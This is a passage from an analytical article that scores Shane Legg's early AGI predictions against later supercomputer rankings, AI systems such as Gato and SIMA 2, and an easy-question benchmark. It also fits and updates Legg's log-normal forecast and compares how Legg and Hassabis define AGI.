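| Which reward-learning algorithm the brain uses "should clear up in the next year or so" | About the end of 2010 | Researchers still disagree | Miss |
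| Neuroscientists studying the cortex "aren't going to be of much use to AGI efforts" | At least until the end of 2014 | Deep learning took off without them | Hit |
| Generative models that "essentially fill the role of cortex within an AGI" | December 2019 | The transformer came in 2017, broadly capable models around 2023 | Late |
| Petaflop desktop computers "widely available" | Early 2020s | A sixth of a petaflop in 32-bit arithmetic, just over one in 8-bit | Miss, unless low precision counts |
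| "Powerful algorithms that explain and replicate deep belief networks" | Early 2020s | Better networks replaced them, and nobody fully explained either | Too vague to score |
| The brain's reinforcement learning "fairly well understood" | Early 2020s | The outline held up, the details are in dispute | Half right |
| "No practical theory of Friendly AI" | Early 2020s | There was none | Hit |
| "An impressive proto-AGI" | End of 2019 | DeepMind's Gato in May 2022, without sound | Late |
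| A machine that learns many games from raw perception and transfers between them, as a sign that AGI is close | None | DeepMind's SIMA 2 in November 2025 did some of this | Open |

### The supercomputers

Legg's chart of LINPACK scores put the first one-exaflops machine (10^18 FLOPS) in 2019. He marked the point in grey because it was nine years away and relied on IBM's early plans. Underneath, he made the looser prediction that the pattern of growth would "roughly hold" and take the fastest machines to about 10^18 FLOPS by 2020.

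In June 2020 the Japanese machine Fugaku took first place in TOP500's twice-yearly world ranking with 415.5 petaflops (a petaflops is 10^15 FLOPS) (TOP500, 2020). By November its score was 442.01 petaflops, according to RIKEN (2020), the institute that runs it. In May 2022 Frontier, in the United States, became the first listed machine to pass one exaflops (1,000 petaflops), with a score of 1.102 exaflops (TOP500, *ORNL's Frontier First to Break the Exaflop Ceiling*, 2022).

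Legg's prediction of a one-exaflops machine by 2020 was off by a bit more than a factor of two in speed, or 17 months in time, which isn't bad for an exponential trend. The fastest machine of November 2009 scored about 1.76 petaflops, so reaching one exaflops took just over nine doublings, and eight of them had happened by November 2020. The error is larger if "by 2020" means by the start of the year, when the fastest machine, Summit, had only about a seventh of an exaflops.

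The score might also improve. insideHPC's *Frontier Named No. 1 Supercomputer on TOP500 List* (2022) noted that, by many accounts, China already had two exascale machines when Frontier appeared, one of them for more than a year, but did not submit them to the TOP500 list. That would put the first exascale machine in spring 2021 or somewhat earlier, only a few months later than predicted.

The prediction of 10^20 FLOPS before 2030 fares much worse on the same measure. China's LineShine leads the November 2026 list with 2.198 exaflops, according to TOP500 (2026). That is five times Fugaku's score from six years earlier, but speed would have to increase another 45-fold in about three years to meet the prediction. At the pace of the past six years, the fastest machine would reach 10^20 FLOPS around 2041. All 500 machines on the list add up to 19.57 exaflops, less than a fifth of the target (翁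 (2026), in *全CPU架构，中国超算“灵晟”蝉联世界第一*).

But AI supercomputers have already passed 10^20 FLOPS by a different count. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) puts xAI's Colossus at 2 × 10^20 FLOPS in March 2025, nearly five years before Legg's deadline.

Most of the gap between the two figures comes from precision. LINPACK solves a huge system of equations in 64-bit arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits. Colossus's figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps three or four. Rounding errors mostly do little harm in training a neural network, because training makes a vast number of small corrections. Chip designers can also fit many more low-precision multipliers into the same area. The American supercomputer El Capitan scores 1.809 exaflops on LINPACK and 16.7 on a test that does much of the work in lower precision, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts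 at No. 1* (2026). LineShine's score on that test is only 3.6 times its LINPACK score, because it has no accelerators designed for low precision.

The two figures also differ because a LINPACK score is the speed a machine reached on a real calculation, while Pilz and colleagues add up the chips' advertised maximum speeds. Owners also have to volunteer their machines for the TOP500, and most AI companies don't.

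Microsoft's Eagle, which has 14,400 of Nvidia's H100 chips, scores 561.2 petaflops on LINPACK, or about 39 trillion FLOPS per chip. At that rate, the 200,000 chips in Colossus would score roughly 8 exaflops. That would easily have topped the supercomputer list, but it is less than a tenth of 10^20 FLOPS. Epoch AI estimates that by May 2026 the largest AI data centre, Meta's Prometheus, had the capacity of about 760,000 H100s. That would come to roughly 3 × 10^19 FLOPS on LINPACK, and probably less in practice, because some newer AI chips use less of their area for high-precision arithmetic.

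Legg's chart used LINPACK scores, so strictly his prediction should be judged by them, and it will probably miss. But he wanted the chart to show that computing power would not hold AGI back, and 16-bit arithmetic is the better measure of that. His estimate for the brain, synapses multiplied by firing rate, doesn't require LINPACK's 16 digits of precision. He also switched measures himself, giving a figure for a desktop PC in the same post that was for 32-bit arithmetic.

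### The Halloween scenario

The October 2009 talk included three assumptions about the early 2020s. The one about petaflop desktops did rather badly, though Wood considered it a "fairly modest extrapolation". In his December 2009 post, Legg put a PC with two high-end graphics cards at 10^13 FLOPS. In late 2022, two of Nvidia's RTX 4090s, then its fastest gaming card, had a theoretical peak of about 1.7 × 10^14 FLOPS, or 0.17 petaflops, in the same 32-bit arithmetic. The pair could just exceed a petaflop in 8-bit arithmetic, and a lenient judge could accept that because 8-bit is good enough for running many neural networks.

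The calculation that in 2024 a PC would match Legg's estimate for the brain fails even under lenient scoring. The PC would have needed 10^16 FLOPS, about 60 times what the two cards could do.

The second assumption was that researchers would have powerful algorithms to "explain and replicate" deep belief networks. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had introduced these networks in 2006 as a way of training many layers. They stacked simple networks called restricted Boltzmann machines and trained them one at a time. The bottom one learned to reproduce the raw data, and each one above learned to reproduce the patterns found by the one below it. Researchers could already build deep belief networks in 2009, so it is unclear what "replicate" was supposed to add. The wording is Wood's, and he may have muddled it, since he connects restricted Boltzmann machines with the assumption about the brain's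 reward system instead.

During the 2010s, researchers found that they could train all the layers at once, and largely abandoned deep belief networks. They still have no generally accepted theory of why deep networks work as well as they do. The assumption was therefore right if it meant that deep learning would become powerful, but not if it meant that people would understand it.

The third assumption, that reinforcement learning in the brain would be fairly well understood, is a closer call, but it has not quite been met because researchers still disagree about the basic algorithm. Many neurons that release dopamine fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, as temporal-difference learning requires. In 2020 researchers at DeepMind and Harvard refined this account, reporting that in mice some of these neurons behave as if they expect large rewards and others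 as if they expect small ones, so together they represent a range of outcomes. But in 2022 Jeong and colleagues argued in *Science* that dopamine release in mice fits a different kind of learning, in which the animal works backwards from a reward to its likely causes.

Legg was too optimistic about the details. In *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* he expected the choice among three candidate algorithms to become clear within a year or so, but sixteen years later it is still unclear.

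Legg concluded from these assumptions that many groups would work on brain-like designs for AGI, and that those with promising results would get time on exaflop supercomputers. The designs are not especially brain-like, but the prediction about supercomputers was pretty good. In 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors for OpenAI, which had already got promising results with smaller language models. The machine could probably do about one exaflop (10^18 FLOPS) in 16-bit arithmetic.

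He was also right that there would be no practical theory of Friendly AI, a framework for building AI that stays safe however intelligent it becomes. When OpenAI set up a team to work on this in July 2023, it wrote that "we don't have a solution for steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". This was an easy prediction, though, because hard problems usually remain unsolved a dozen years later.

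### A substitute for the cortex

The prediction about the cortex matters most, because Legg saw the cortex as the hardest part of the problem. He expected "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to fill its role within ten years, a period that ended in December 2019.

Researchers at Google published the transformer in 2017 as a method for translating text. A transformer processes each word or piece of a word using information from the others, weighted by their relevance to it, and repeats this over many layers. Large language models use a version that draws only on earlier text and learns to predict what comes next.

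Legg's description fits such a model surprisingly well. The model is generative, since it produces new text, and temporal, since it works through a sequence in order. It is also hierarchical, at least loosely, because later layers build on the output of earlier ones.

The route was different from the ones he listed. Besides deep belief networks, he named temporal graphical models, liquid computation (which feeds signals through a fixed, tangled network and trains only the readout) and slow feature analysis (which looks for properties of the input that change slowly). The transformer draws little on any of these, though deep belief networks had a looser influence. They showed that a network could first learn the structure of unlabelled data and then adapt to a particular task, as OpenAI's first GPT did with text in 2018. Legg's list also ended in "etc.", so it is hard to say that he excluded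 anything.

The best-known candidate at the 2019 deadline was OpenAI's GPT-2. It could write passable paragraphs, but they often became incoherent, and it could not process images or sound, so it fell far short of a substitute for the cortex. GPT-4, which OpenAI announced in March 2023, could take in images as well as text and solve a wide range of problems. If GPT-4 qualifies, Legg's prediction came true a little over three years late.

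It is hard to settle whether today's models are a good enough substitute for the cortex, because Legg wrote "within an AGI", and nobody can be sure that a part is sufficient until the whole machine works. The models still lack abilities that people have, but not all of these depend on the cortex alone. For example, Legg complained to Patel in 2023 that language models had no episodic memory, which in the brain depends heavily on the hippocampus, a separate structure. A model could therefore be a decent substitute for the cortex and still be missing other parts.

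Legg also predicted that neuroscientists studying the cortex would be of little use to AGI for at least five years, and this held up well. The networks behind deep learning's 2012 breakthrough in image recognition took some inspiration from studies of the visual cortex, but those studies were about fifty years old.

### Gato and the proto-AGI

In his post of 31 December 2011, Legg defined an impressive proto-AGI as one system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, all "essentially learnt rather than preprogrammed". It would also solve a range of simple problems, including novel ones. At the end of 2019, learned systems existed for each of these abilities, but no well-known system combined them all.

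DeepMind published Gato in May 2022, in a paper by Reed and colleagues called *A Generalist Agent*. Gato is a single transformer with about 1.2 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a network learns. The researchers converted text, image patches, the angles of a robot's joints and presses of game buttons into one kind of sequence, and Gato learned to predict the next item. When that item was an action, the researchers sent it to the game or the robot, added the result to the sequence and let Gato predict again.

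DeepMind trained Gato on 604 control tasks, mostly by having it imitate recordings of specialised expert agents. It reached at least half the expert's score on more than 450 of them. It matched or beat the average human score on 23 Atari games, wrote captions for images, held simple conversations and stacked blocks with a real robot arm. When the blocks had shapes it had not trained on, it stacked them successfully about half the time.

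There is a good case for scoring most of Legg's list as late hits. Gato came 28 months after the deadline, arguably only because nobody had tried very hard to build such a system earlier. It was smaller than GPT-2, so a determined laboratory could probably have built something similar in 2019. But Legg predicted what he would see, so his dates had to account for what people would choose to work on as well as what they could do.

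Two other objections are stronger. Gato could not process sound, which Legg explicitly required, and its results on novel problems were mixed. When the researchers left the Atari game Boxing out of Gato's initial training and then trained Gato on it, the earlier training gave it no advantage over a network trained from scratch. They suspected that Boxing looked too different from the rest of the data.

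If sound is required, the prediction took longer to come true. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, announced in March 2025, added robot movement to Gemini 2.0, a model that already handled text, images and sound. By then all the abilities on the list had been combined, and performance on new problems was far better, but the prediction was more than five years late. It is probably fair to say that Gato was most of a proto-AGI and that Legg's prediction was two to five years late.

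He also helped bring about the outcome, since his own company built both systems. This makes his prediction slightly less impressive as foresight than if strangers had fulfilled it.

### Learning many games

The 2011 questionnaire asked Legg for a milestone after which he would expect human-level AI within five years. He called this a difficult question and said "we'll be getting close" when a machine can learn to play a very wide range of games from a stream of perceptual input and transfer its understanding between them.

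DeepMind reached the first half early. In 2015 it published an agent that learned 49 Atari games from screen pixels and the score, using the same algorithm and settings for each. In 2020 its Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in the usual Atari test set. But both agents trained a separate network for each game, so learning one game didn't help with the next. Gato played many games with one network but transferred little, as the Boxing result shows.

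SIMA 2, which Google DeepMind presented in November 2025, came closer. It plays three-dimensional video games by looking at the screen and using a virtual keyboard and mouse, with a Gemini model to interpret instructions and reason about what to do. Its success rate was roughly double that of its 2024 predecessor. It also carried out tasks in games it had not trained on, and DeepMind reported that it could apply what it had learned about mining in one game to harvesting in another.

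That is the kind of transfer Legg had in mind. Still, most of SIMA 2's games involve exploring, gathering and building, which is hardly a "really wide range". Much of its skill came from recordings of human players, and much of its general understanding came from Gemini, which had learned from text and images rather than from playing games. DeepMind reported that SIMA 2 struggled with very long tasks and had a short memory of what it had done.

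If SIMA 2 counts, the five years in the question run until late 2030, close to the date Hassabis gave. If it doesn't, the five years have not begun. Language models may also have made Legg's milestone less informative. In 2011 it was natural to assume that a machine would learn to act in games before it could write essays or computer programs, but AI developed in nearly the opposite order.

### Where the reasoning was strong and weak

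The hardware predictions were right about how much computing power AI would have, but partly for a reason that Legg's 2009 argument left out. He extended a curve of supercomputer speeds, but much of the growth since then has come from low-precision chips and enormous budgets. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the number of chips in the leading AI supercomputers and the speed of each chip both grew about 1.6-fold a year, while the hardware cost nearly doubled annually. Colossus cost about $7 billion. This pattern fits his curve much less well than it fits the argument he gave Patel in 2023, that better algorithms attract more investment.

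It also means future growth depends heavily on money and electricity. Pilz and colleagues calculated that if the trends continued, the leading machine of 2030 would reach 2 × 10^22 FLOPS in 16-bit arithmetic, 200 times Legg's figure. It would also cost $200 billion and need as much power as nine nuclear reactors supply.

Neuroscience contributed less than Legg hoped, since the design that succeeded came from research on machine translation. His defence of reinforcement learning has held up better, because developers now routinely use it to turn language models into assistants and agents.

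Among Legg's predictions about algorithms, the cortex substitute and the proto-AGI both arrived in roughly the form he described, but late. The proto-AGI took 10.4 years from the 2011 post instead of 8 if Gato counts, an overrun of 30%, or 13.2 years if Gemini Robotics does, an overrun of 65%. Stretching the time to Legg's mean date of 2028 in the same proportions would put AGI between 2033 and 2039. However, one prediction is very weak evidence for such a correction, and progress since 2022 has been much faster than in the decade before, so AGI may not be delayed in the same way.

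## Turning the forecast into probabilities and updating it

Legg described his forecast as log-normal, with a mode of 2025 and a mean of 2028. Once a log-normal curve has a starting date, it has only two adjustable numbers, so his two dates determine the probability he gave to each year. Except where the text names a source, the figures below are this reference's own calculations.

### Recovering the curve

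The start of 2010 is the natural place to begin counting, because Legg published the forecast in December 2009. The mode is then 15 years and the mean 18 years. Let μ be the average of the logarithm of the waiting time and σ its standard deviation, as in the builder's forecast. Then:

mode = e^(μ − σ²)

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Dividing the second equation by the first removes μ, which leaves σ as the only unknown:

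σ² = (2/3) × ln(mean/mode) = (2/3) × ln(18/15) = 0.1215, so σ = 0.349

μ = ln(mode) + σ² = 2.708 + 0.1215 = 2.830

The median is e^μ, or 16.9 years, which puts it in early December 2026. The chance that AGI arrives within t years is Φ((ln t − μ)/σ), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution (bell curve) that lies below x.

| AGI arrives | Chance on Legg's curve |
|---|---|
| Before 2018 | 2% |
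| Before 2025 | 36% |
| By the end of 2026 | 50% |
| Before 2028 | 57% |
| Before 2030 | 68% |
| By the end of 2030 | 73% |
| By the end of 2036 | 91% |
| Before 2040 | 95% |

The forecast puts 27% of the probability in the 2030s, which fits Legg's remark that those years pulled his mean above his mode. Reading "2025" and "2028" as the middle of each year instead of the start would move the median to mid-2027 but change little else.

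Legg also published a 90% range, 2018 to 2036, which we can use to check the curve. One common way to choose a 90% range is to take the shortest one. Here it runs from early 2018 to mid-2037, very close to Legg's range, and the curve has 89% of its probability between the start of 2018 and the end of 2036. Another common way is to leave 5% at each end, but that gives mid-2019 to early 2040, which doesn't match. The shortest range is earlier because the curve is lopsided, so leaving out more of the thin late tail makes room for more of the likely early years.

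Legg's published mode, mean and range are consistent with one another, and he was probably quoting the shortest 90% range. Any later scoring should therefore use about 9%, not 5%, as the probability he gave to AGI arriving after 2036.

### Removing the years that have passed

Nearly half of this probability fell in the years through December 2026, and by Legg's own account AGI did not arrive in those years. Updating on non-arrival means removing that part and scaling up the rest to total 100%.

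Suppose you have lost a key and it is equally likely to be in any of ten drawers, so each has a 10% chance. After you search five and find nothing, each of the other five has a 20% chance. You haven't learned anything specific about those five drawers, but their probabilities must now add up to 100%.

For a forecast of a date, the rule is:

chance by year T, given no arrival by year t = (F(T) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

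On the original curve, the chance of AGI by April 2026, when Hassabis spoke to Stebbings, was 45%, and the chance by April 2031 was 74%. Given that AGI had not arrived by April 2026, the updated chance of it arriving within five years was (74 − 45) / (100 − 45), or 53%.

That matches his "very good chance" only if he was using the phrase loosely. The 74% seems to fit the phrase better, but it is the probability as of 2010, before any years had passed without AGI.

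The updated median fits his answer better. Someone who had started with Legg's curve and learned only that AGI had not arrived in sixteen years would have given even odds of it by late 2030, almost exactly 20 years after DeepMind's founding. The match is partly luck, and it makes the forecast look better than it is. The curve's original median was December 2026, and it moved to 2030 only because the earlier years passed without AGI.

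By early December 2026 the updated median had moved to mid-2031 and the mean to late 2032. The chance of AGI before 2028 was 14%, down from the original 57%.

The median will keep moving for as long as AGI fails to arrive:

| If AGI has not arrived by | Updated median | Remaining wait |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2010 | December 2026 | 16.9 years |
| Start of 2020 | Mid-2027 | 7.4 years |
| Start of 2024 | Spring 2029 | 5.3 years |
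| Early December 2026 | Mid-2031 | 4.5 years |
| Start of 2030 | Start of 2034 | 4.0 years |
| Start of 2035 | Mid-2038 | 3.6 years |

From 2024 onwards the wait barely shrinks. A forecaster using this curve could correctly say "about even odds within five years" in 2024, 2030 and 2035 without changing the underlying forecast. Critics of AI forecasts often joke that AGI is always a few years away, and under this curve that would be the right answer, at least for a while. A five-year forecast from Hassabis therefore can't by itself show whether the project is on schedule.

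### Keeping a date and keeping a distribution

In his 2011 questionnaire Legg gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2028. He repeated that estimate to Patel in 2023, and *Shane Legg’s Vision* (Losey, 2023) also reported that he stood by his earlier prediction. In December 2025 he gave a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*), meaning an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. In November 2026 he raised the figure to 65%.

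Legg's forecast in effect became more optimistic during the fourteen years he repeated the same number, before he raised it slightly. If a builder gives even odds on Monday of finishing by Friday, and still gives even odds on Thursday night, something during the week must have encouraged him, because four days without finishing should otherwise have lowered his estimate.

The table compares what Legg said with what his old forecasts would have implied if he had updated them only on the fact that AGI had not yet arrived. The questionnaire column needs a second curve. His three questionnaire answers fit a log-normal distribution of years from 2010 very well, with a median of 18 years and σ of about 0.63.

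| Date | Legg's stated chance by 2028 | 2009 curve, updated | Questionnaire curve, updated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 50% | 57% | 50% |
| October 2023 | 50% | 40% | 25% |
| December 2025 | 50% (minimal AGI) | 24% | 13% |
| End of November 2026 | 65% (minimal AGI) | 14% | 7% |

The gap was modest in 2023, at least on the 2009 curve, and very large by late 2026. The yearly chance of AGI needed for even odds by the start of 2028 was about 4% in 2011, 15% by October 2023 and 29% by December 2025. As Legg kept the date fixed, he became steadily more optimistic about each remaining year.

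"By 2028" could also mean by the end of that year, in which case the 2009 curve gives 26% instead of 14%, still far below 65%.

There are two explanations for the difference. One is that Legg changed his mind because of new evidence. A 14% chance is odds of about 1 to 6, while 65% is odds of almost 2 to 1. To get from one to the other, he would need to have seen evidence about eleven times as likely if AGI arrives before 2028 as if it arrives later. That is a demanding requirement, because much of AI's startling progress would probably also have happened if AGI were going to arrive in 2032.

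The other explanation is that the target is lower. In 2009 Legg was forecasting "roughly human level AGI", which may be more demanding than minimal AGI. In the December 2025 interview he expected full AGI, covering the whole range of human cognition, three to six years after minimal AGI, which means 2031 to 2034 if counted from 2028. The 2009 curve, updated to December 2025, had its median in late 2030. So if "roughly human level" meant close to full AGI, his 2025 view was near his old forecast or slightly later. If it meant minimal AGI, he had become far more confident. Both explanations could be partly true.

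### How much depends on the assumptions

Starting the count in 2010 is a judgment call. Legg said he had been predicting 2025 since about 1999, so the count could also start in 2000, which gives a mode of 25 years, a mean of 28 years and a σ of 0.27. This changes the tail of the distribution but hardly moves the median.

Legg's curve also leaves no room for AGI never arriving. *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* (2011), a LessWrong discussion, shows how to include that possibility. One commenter starts with 90% confidence that AI is possible and spreads the 90% evenly over the years 2000 to 2100. If nothing has arrived after 11 years, confidence falls only to 89%. It is still about 82% after 50 years, but it drops to 47% after 90, when few of the possible years remain. With the same 10% chance of "never", Legg's forecast would put the chance that AGI ever arrives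 at 90% in 2010 and 82% in December 2026, if it hasn't arrived by then.

| Assumption | Within five years of April 2026 | Before 2028, as of early December 2026 | Median, as of early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main calculation | 53% | 14% | Mid-2031 |
| Counting from 2000 | 45% | 11% | Mid-2032 |
| 10% chance of never | 44% | 11% | Late 2032 |
| Questionnaire answers | 30% | 7% | Mid-2036 |

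None of these choices justifies the 65%. The questionnaire matters most because of its long tail, and compared with Legg's answers there in 2011, Hassabis's "very good chance" looks clearly more optimistic.

Some evidence also supports starting the count in 2010. Starting in 2000 puts only about 80% of the probability between 2018 and the end of 2036, whereas Legg said he put 90% there. Starting in 1956, when AI began as a field, is even worse because it implies a 5% chance that AGI had already arrived when Legg wrote the post.

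A start in 1956 makes more sense for a different kind of calculation. A report by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, estimates the probability of AGI by a given date before considering any specific evidence about how to build it. In one version, each calendar year is a trial, and the first has a 1 in 300 chance of success. Each failed year makes success in the next look slightly less likely, so by 2021 the yearly chance is roughly 1 in 365. Given that AGI had not been built by the end of 2020, this method gives a 4% chance of it by 2036, compared with about 90% from Legg's curve updated to the same date.

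The two calculations treat a year without AGI in opposite ways. In Open Philanthropy's version, failure suggests that the problem is hard. On Legg's curve, the yearly chance keeps rising, from 3% in 2019 to 13% in 2027, as if researchers were working through a known series of steps. The report also considers versions that count researchers or computing power instead of years, and Open Philanthropy intends its figures as a starting point, to which people add what they know. Still, the gap between 4% and 90% gives an idea of how much of Legg's forecast rested on his reading of the hardware and the neuroscience, which stays fixed when the forecast is updated only because AGI hasn't arrived.

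### What the arithmetic leaves out

As of December 2026, Legg's curve gives a 14% chance of AGI before 2028. The only fact about the past sixteen years used in the calculation is that AGI did not arrive, so the chance would be the same if all AI research had stopped in 2012. Language models, the money companies have put into AI and everything the systems can do don't affect the result.

Much of that evidence points to earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of AI progress and found that most people had expected too little. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. Todd's own extrapolations from March 2025 were also too slow, even though the article containing them took AGI by 2030 seriously. AI company leaders, however, were mostly a little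 too optimistic. In November 2026 AI systems helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old problem, and a computer checked the proof. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists this among several results from the same ten days.

It is less clear how far such results should move a forecast of AGI, because a proof is a clean task with a definite answer. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* argues that the year's evidence is less decisive than it first looks, because models still struggle with complex real-world work. Tests of such work include simulated vending machines and a real café where an AI manager has to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. The episode treats the gap between models' performance on clean and messy tasks as one of the biggest open questions in forecasting AGI.

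Hassabis evidently thinks the other evidence outweighs the fact that AGI hasn't arrived yet. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said in October 2026, according to *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026). Updating only on AGI's non-arrival would have pushed his date back by about half a year between April and December. The 14% is therefore useful as a baseline for seeing how much the other evidence has to shift the forecast, but it isn't a good estimate of when AGI will come.

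### What "on track" can mean in numbers

On the loosest reading, a forecast is on track until its 90% range ends. Legg's range extends to the end of 2036, so his forecast was bound to meet this standard in 2026.

A stricter reading compares AGI's arrival with Legg's median. On Legg's curve, there was about a 72% chance that AGI would arrive before autumn 2030, the date the founders' 20 years would imply. Arrival then would be nearly four years later than his median, but that would be an ordinary result for a forecast made two decades ahead.

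Non-arrival counts against the forecast gradually, and how much depends on the alternative. A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates of the AI takeoff?* used a survey whose median answers were 10% by 2028 and 50% by 2050, and fitted an ordinary bell curve to them. Comparing that slower forecast with Legg's gives a rough scale:

| Still no AGI at the start of | Chance on Legg's original curve | Times likelier on the slower forecast |
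|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 43% | 2 |
| 2030 | 32% | 3 |
| 2034 | 16% | 5 |
| 2037 | 9% | 9 |
| 2040 | 5% | 14 |

Reaching 2028 without AGI would therefore be weak evidence against Legg's forecast, and even reaching 2030 without it would not be strong evidence. The forecast would be hard to defend if AGI still had not arrived by 2037.

According to The Decoder, Hassabis said on the podcast that AGI still needs advances in continual learning, long-term planning, memory and consistency. If systems in 2029 have much more computing power but are hardly better at any of these, a date around 2030 will already look doubtful. Rapid progress on all four would make the 14% look far too low.

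## Choosing a definition of AGI and measuring today's systems against it

As of December 2026, no AI system meets either Legg's or Hassabis's definition of AGI. The best systems are close to meeting Legg's on the kinds of questions researchers have tested so far. How far they fall short of Hassabis's is much harder to measure. Legg's definition has become more precise since 2009, so today's version may not be the one he was forecasting.

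### How Legg's target changed

In 2009 Legg forecast "roughly human level AGI" and gave no test for it. He did have a mathematical definition of intelligence from his thesis work, which gives an agent π the score

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate. V is the agent's expected reward there, and K is the length of the shortest program that produces the environment, so simple environments count most. Nobody can calculate this score exactly, and it doesn't define a threshold for human-level intelligence. The score also depends on the programming language, because an environment with a short program in one language may need a long one in another.

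Legg told Patel in 2023 that the choice of language was still unresolved, and that he now saw human intelligence as the natural reference point. But "human level" is still vague, as he had pointed out in the 2011 questionnaire, because a machine's abilities are uneven.

By 2023 his solution was to ignore a machine's strengths and look for gaps. He defined AGI as a machine that can do the cognitive things "that people can typically do, possibly more". He gave more detail about how to test this in a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025):

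1. The machine takes a large set of tests, perhaps thousands, for which the testers know typical human performance. If it falls short on any of them, it is not AGI.
2. If it passes, a team spends a month or two searching for a cognitive task that people can typically do and the machine can't. They may look inside the system. If they still have nothing after a few months, Legg would call it AGI for most practical purposes.

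Legg now calls this level minimal AGI. With a lower bar, a machine could qualify while failing at ordinary tasks. A higher bar would exclude many people, and he takes it for granted that people have general intelligence. He rejected some rival tests for similar reasons. For example, many people would fail a test that required turning $100,000 into a million, while a trading program that can do nothing else might pass.

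Legg places full AGI above minimal AGI. Full AGI covers everything human minds can do, including inventing new physics and writing great symphonies. Superintelligence would be far beyond that, but he admitted every definition of it he had come up with had a significant problem.

"Minimal" is a slightly misleading name, because a system qualifies only when its weakest ability reaches the human level, and by then it will probably be far better than people at most other things.

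### Hassabis's higher bar

Hassabis requires AGI to have all the cognitive capabilities of the human mind. His Einstein test suggests that this bar is closer to Legg's full AGI than to minimal AGI, because almost no human could pass it. As Kanchwala describes it, the test is to train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Without the test, Hassabis's definition could be read as requiring only the abilities that nearly everyone has, such as learning, remembering and planning, which would put his bar close to minimal AGI.

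| Statement | What the system must do | Proposed test |
|---|---|---|
| Legg, 2009 | Reach "roughly human level" | None |
| Legg, 2023, called minimal AGI by 2025 | Every cognitive task that people can typically do | A large set of tests, then a search for failures |
| Legg, 2025, full AGI | The whole range of human cognition, including exceptional feats | None specified |
| Hassabis, 2026 | Everything the human mind can do | The Einstein test, among other requirements |

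A single date can't fit both men's definitions of AGI, because Hassabis's is stricter than Legg's minimal one. A system could meet Legg's and still be unable to come up with a new theory of gravity. Legg estimates that minimal AGI will arrive in about 2028 and full AGI between 2031 and 2034, so by his estimates 2030 is too late for minimal AGI and too early for full AGI. If Legg and Hassabis both predicted 2030, they would be disagreeing about how fast AI will progress.

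The time between the two levels could be shorter than Legg expects, though. His scale suggests that machines will master typical human tasks before exceptional ones, but in mathematics the order has been different. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad when the best models still miscounted objects in pictures. Once machines can do the remaining ordinary tasks, little may be left to do before full AGI.

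Definitions matter even more in comparisons with other forecasters. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, contrasts two recent forecasts. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, predicts AGI in 2027 but doesn't define it. LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters, gives a median of 2050, but its AGI must outperform top-10% experts in 90% of non-physical work at no more than five times the human cost. Much of the 23-year difference could come from the definitions. Legg told Fry that when he questions people whose dates differ from his, he sometimes finds that they expect the same events but use the word "AGI" differently.

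### Easy questions that defeat the best models

The best evidence on Legg's bar comes from an exam that researchers at Google designed to be easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions. One question shows some coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front aren't steaming. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

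The researchers built the exam in four steps:

1. They collected embarrassing AI mistakes that people had shared online, and used them to draw up a list of simple skills.
2. For each skill they wrote new questions. They kept a question only if at least one of five models, including the leading ones of spring 2026, got it wrong at least once in four attempts.
3. They wrote variants of each question, changing names, word order or layout but not the logic.
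4. Four people tried each original question with nothing but pen and paper. The researchers dropped it if fewer than three succeeded, and removed many more in a quality check. This left 136 families of four similar questions.

Each model tried every question six times without tools. The researchers used the results to calculate how often each model would be right on a single attempt, and how often it would get a whole family of questions right four times in a row, which takes 16 correct answers.

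| Model | Developer | Right on a single attempt | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 96.8% | 83.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| People (original questions only) | | 90.8% | Not tested |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt but averaged only 86% when they had to be right every time.

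People were unreliable too. They were wrong 9% of the time, even on questions selected because most of them had answered correctly. If their mistakes were random, they would get 16 in a row right only 21% of the time. Real mistakes cluster on the harder questions, so the true figure would be higher, but people might well score below the best models. Getting 16 in a row right is also a stricter standard than Legg's, which is what people can typically do.

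Some of the models' mistakes are not random, which counts against them. If GPT-6.2 Astra's errors were random, it would get all 16 right about 70% of the time, but it does so 92% of the time, so its errors must be concentrated in a few questions. Giving it four attempts instead of one raises its score by only 0.1 percentage points, so it gets about 11 of the 544 questions wrong almost every time. Legg's search team would be looking for failures like these.

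A few of these questions may be faulty, but most probably aren't. The researchers used another model to review the answers marked wrong from all 18 models, and it flagged only 3% as possibly correct.

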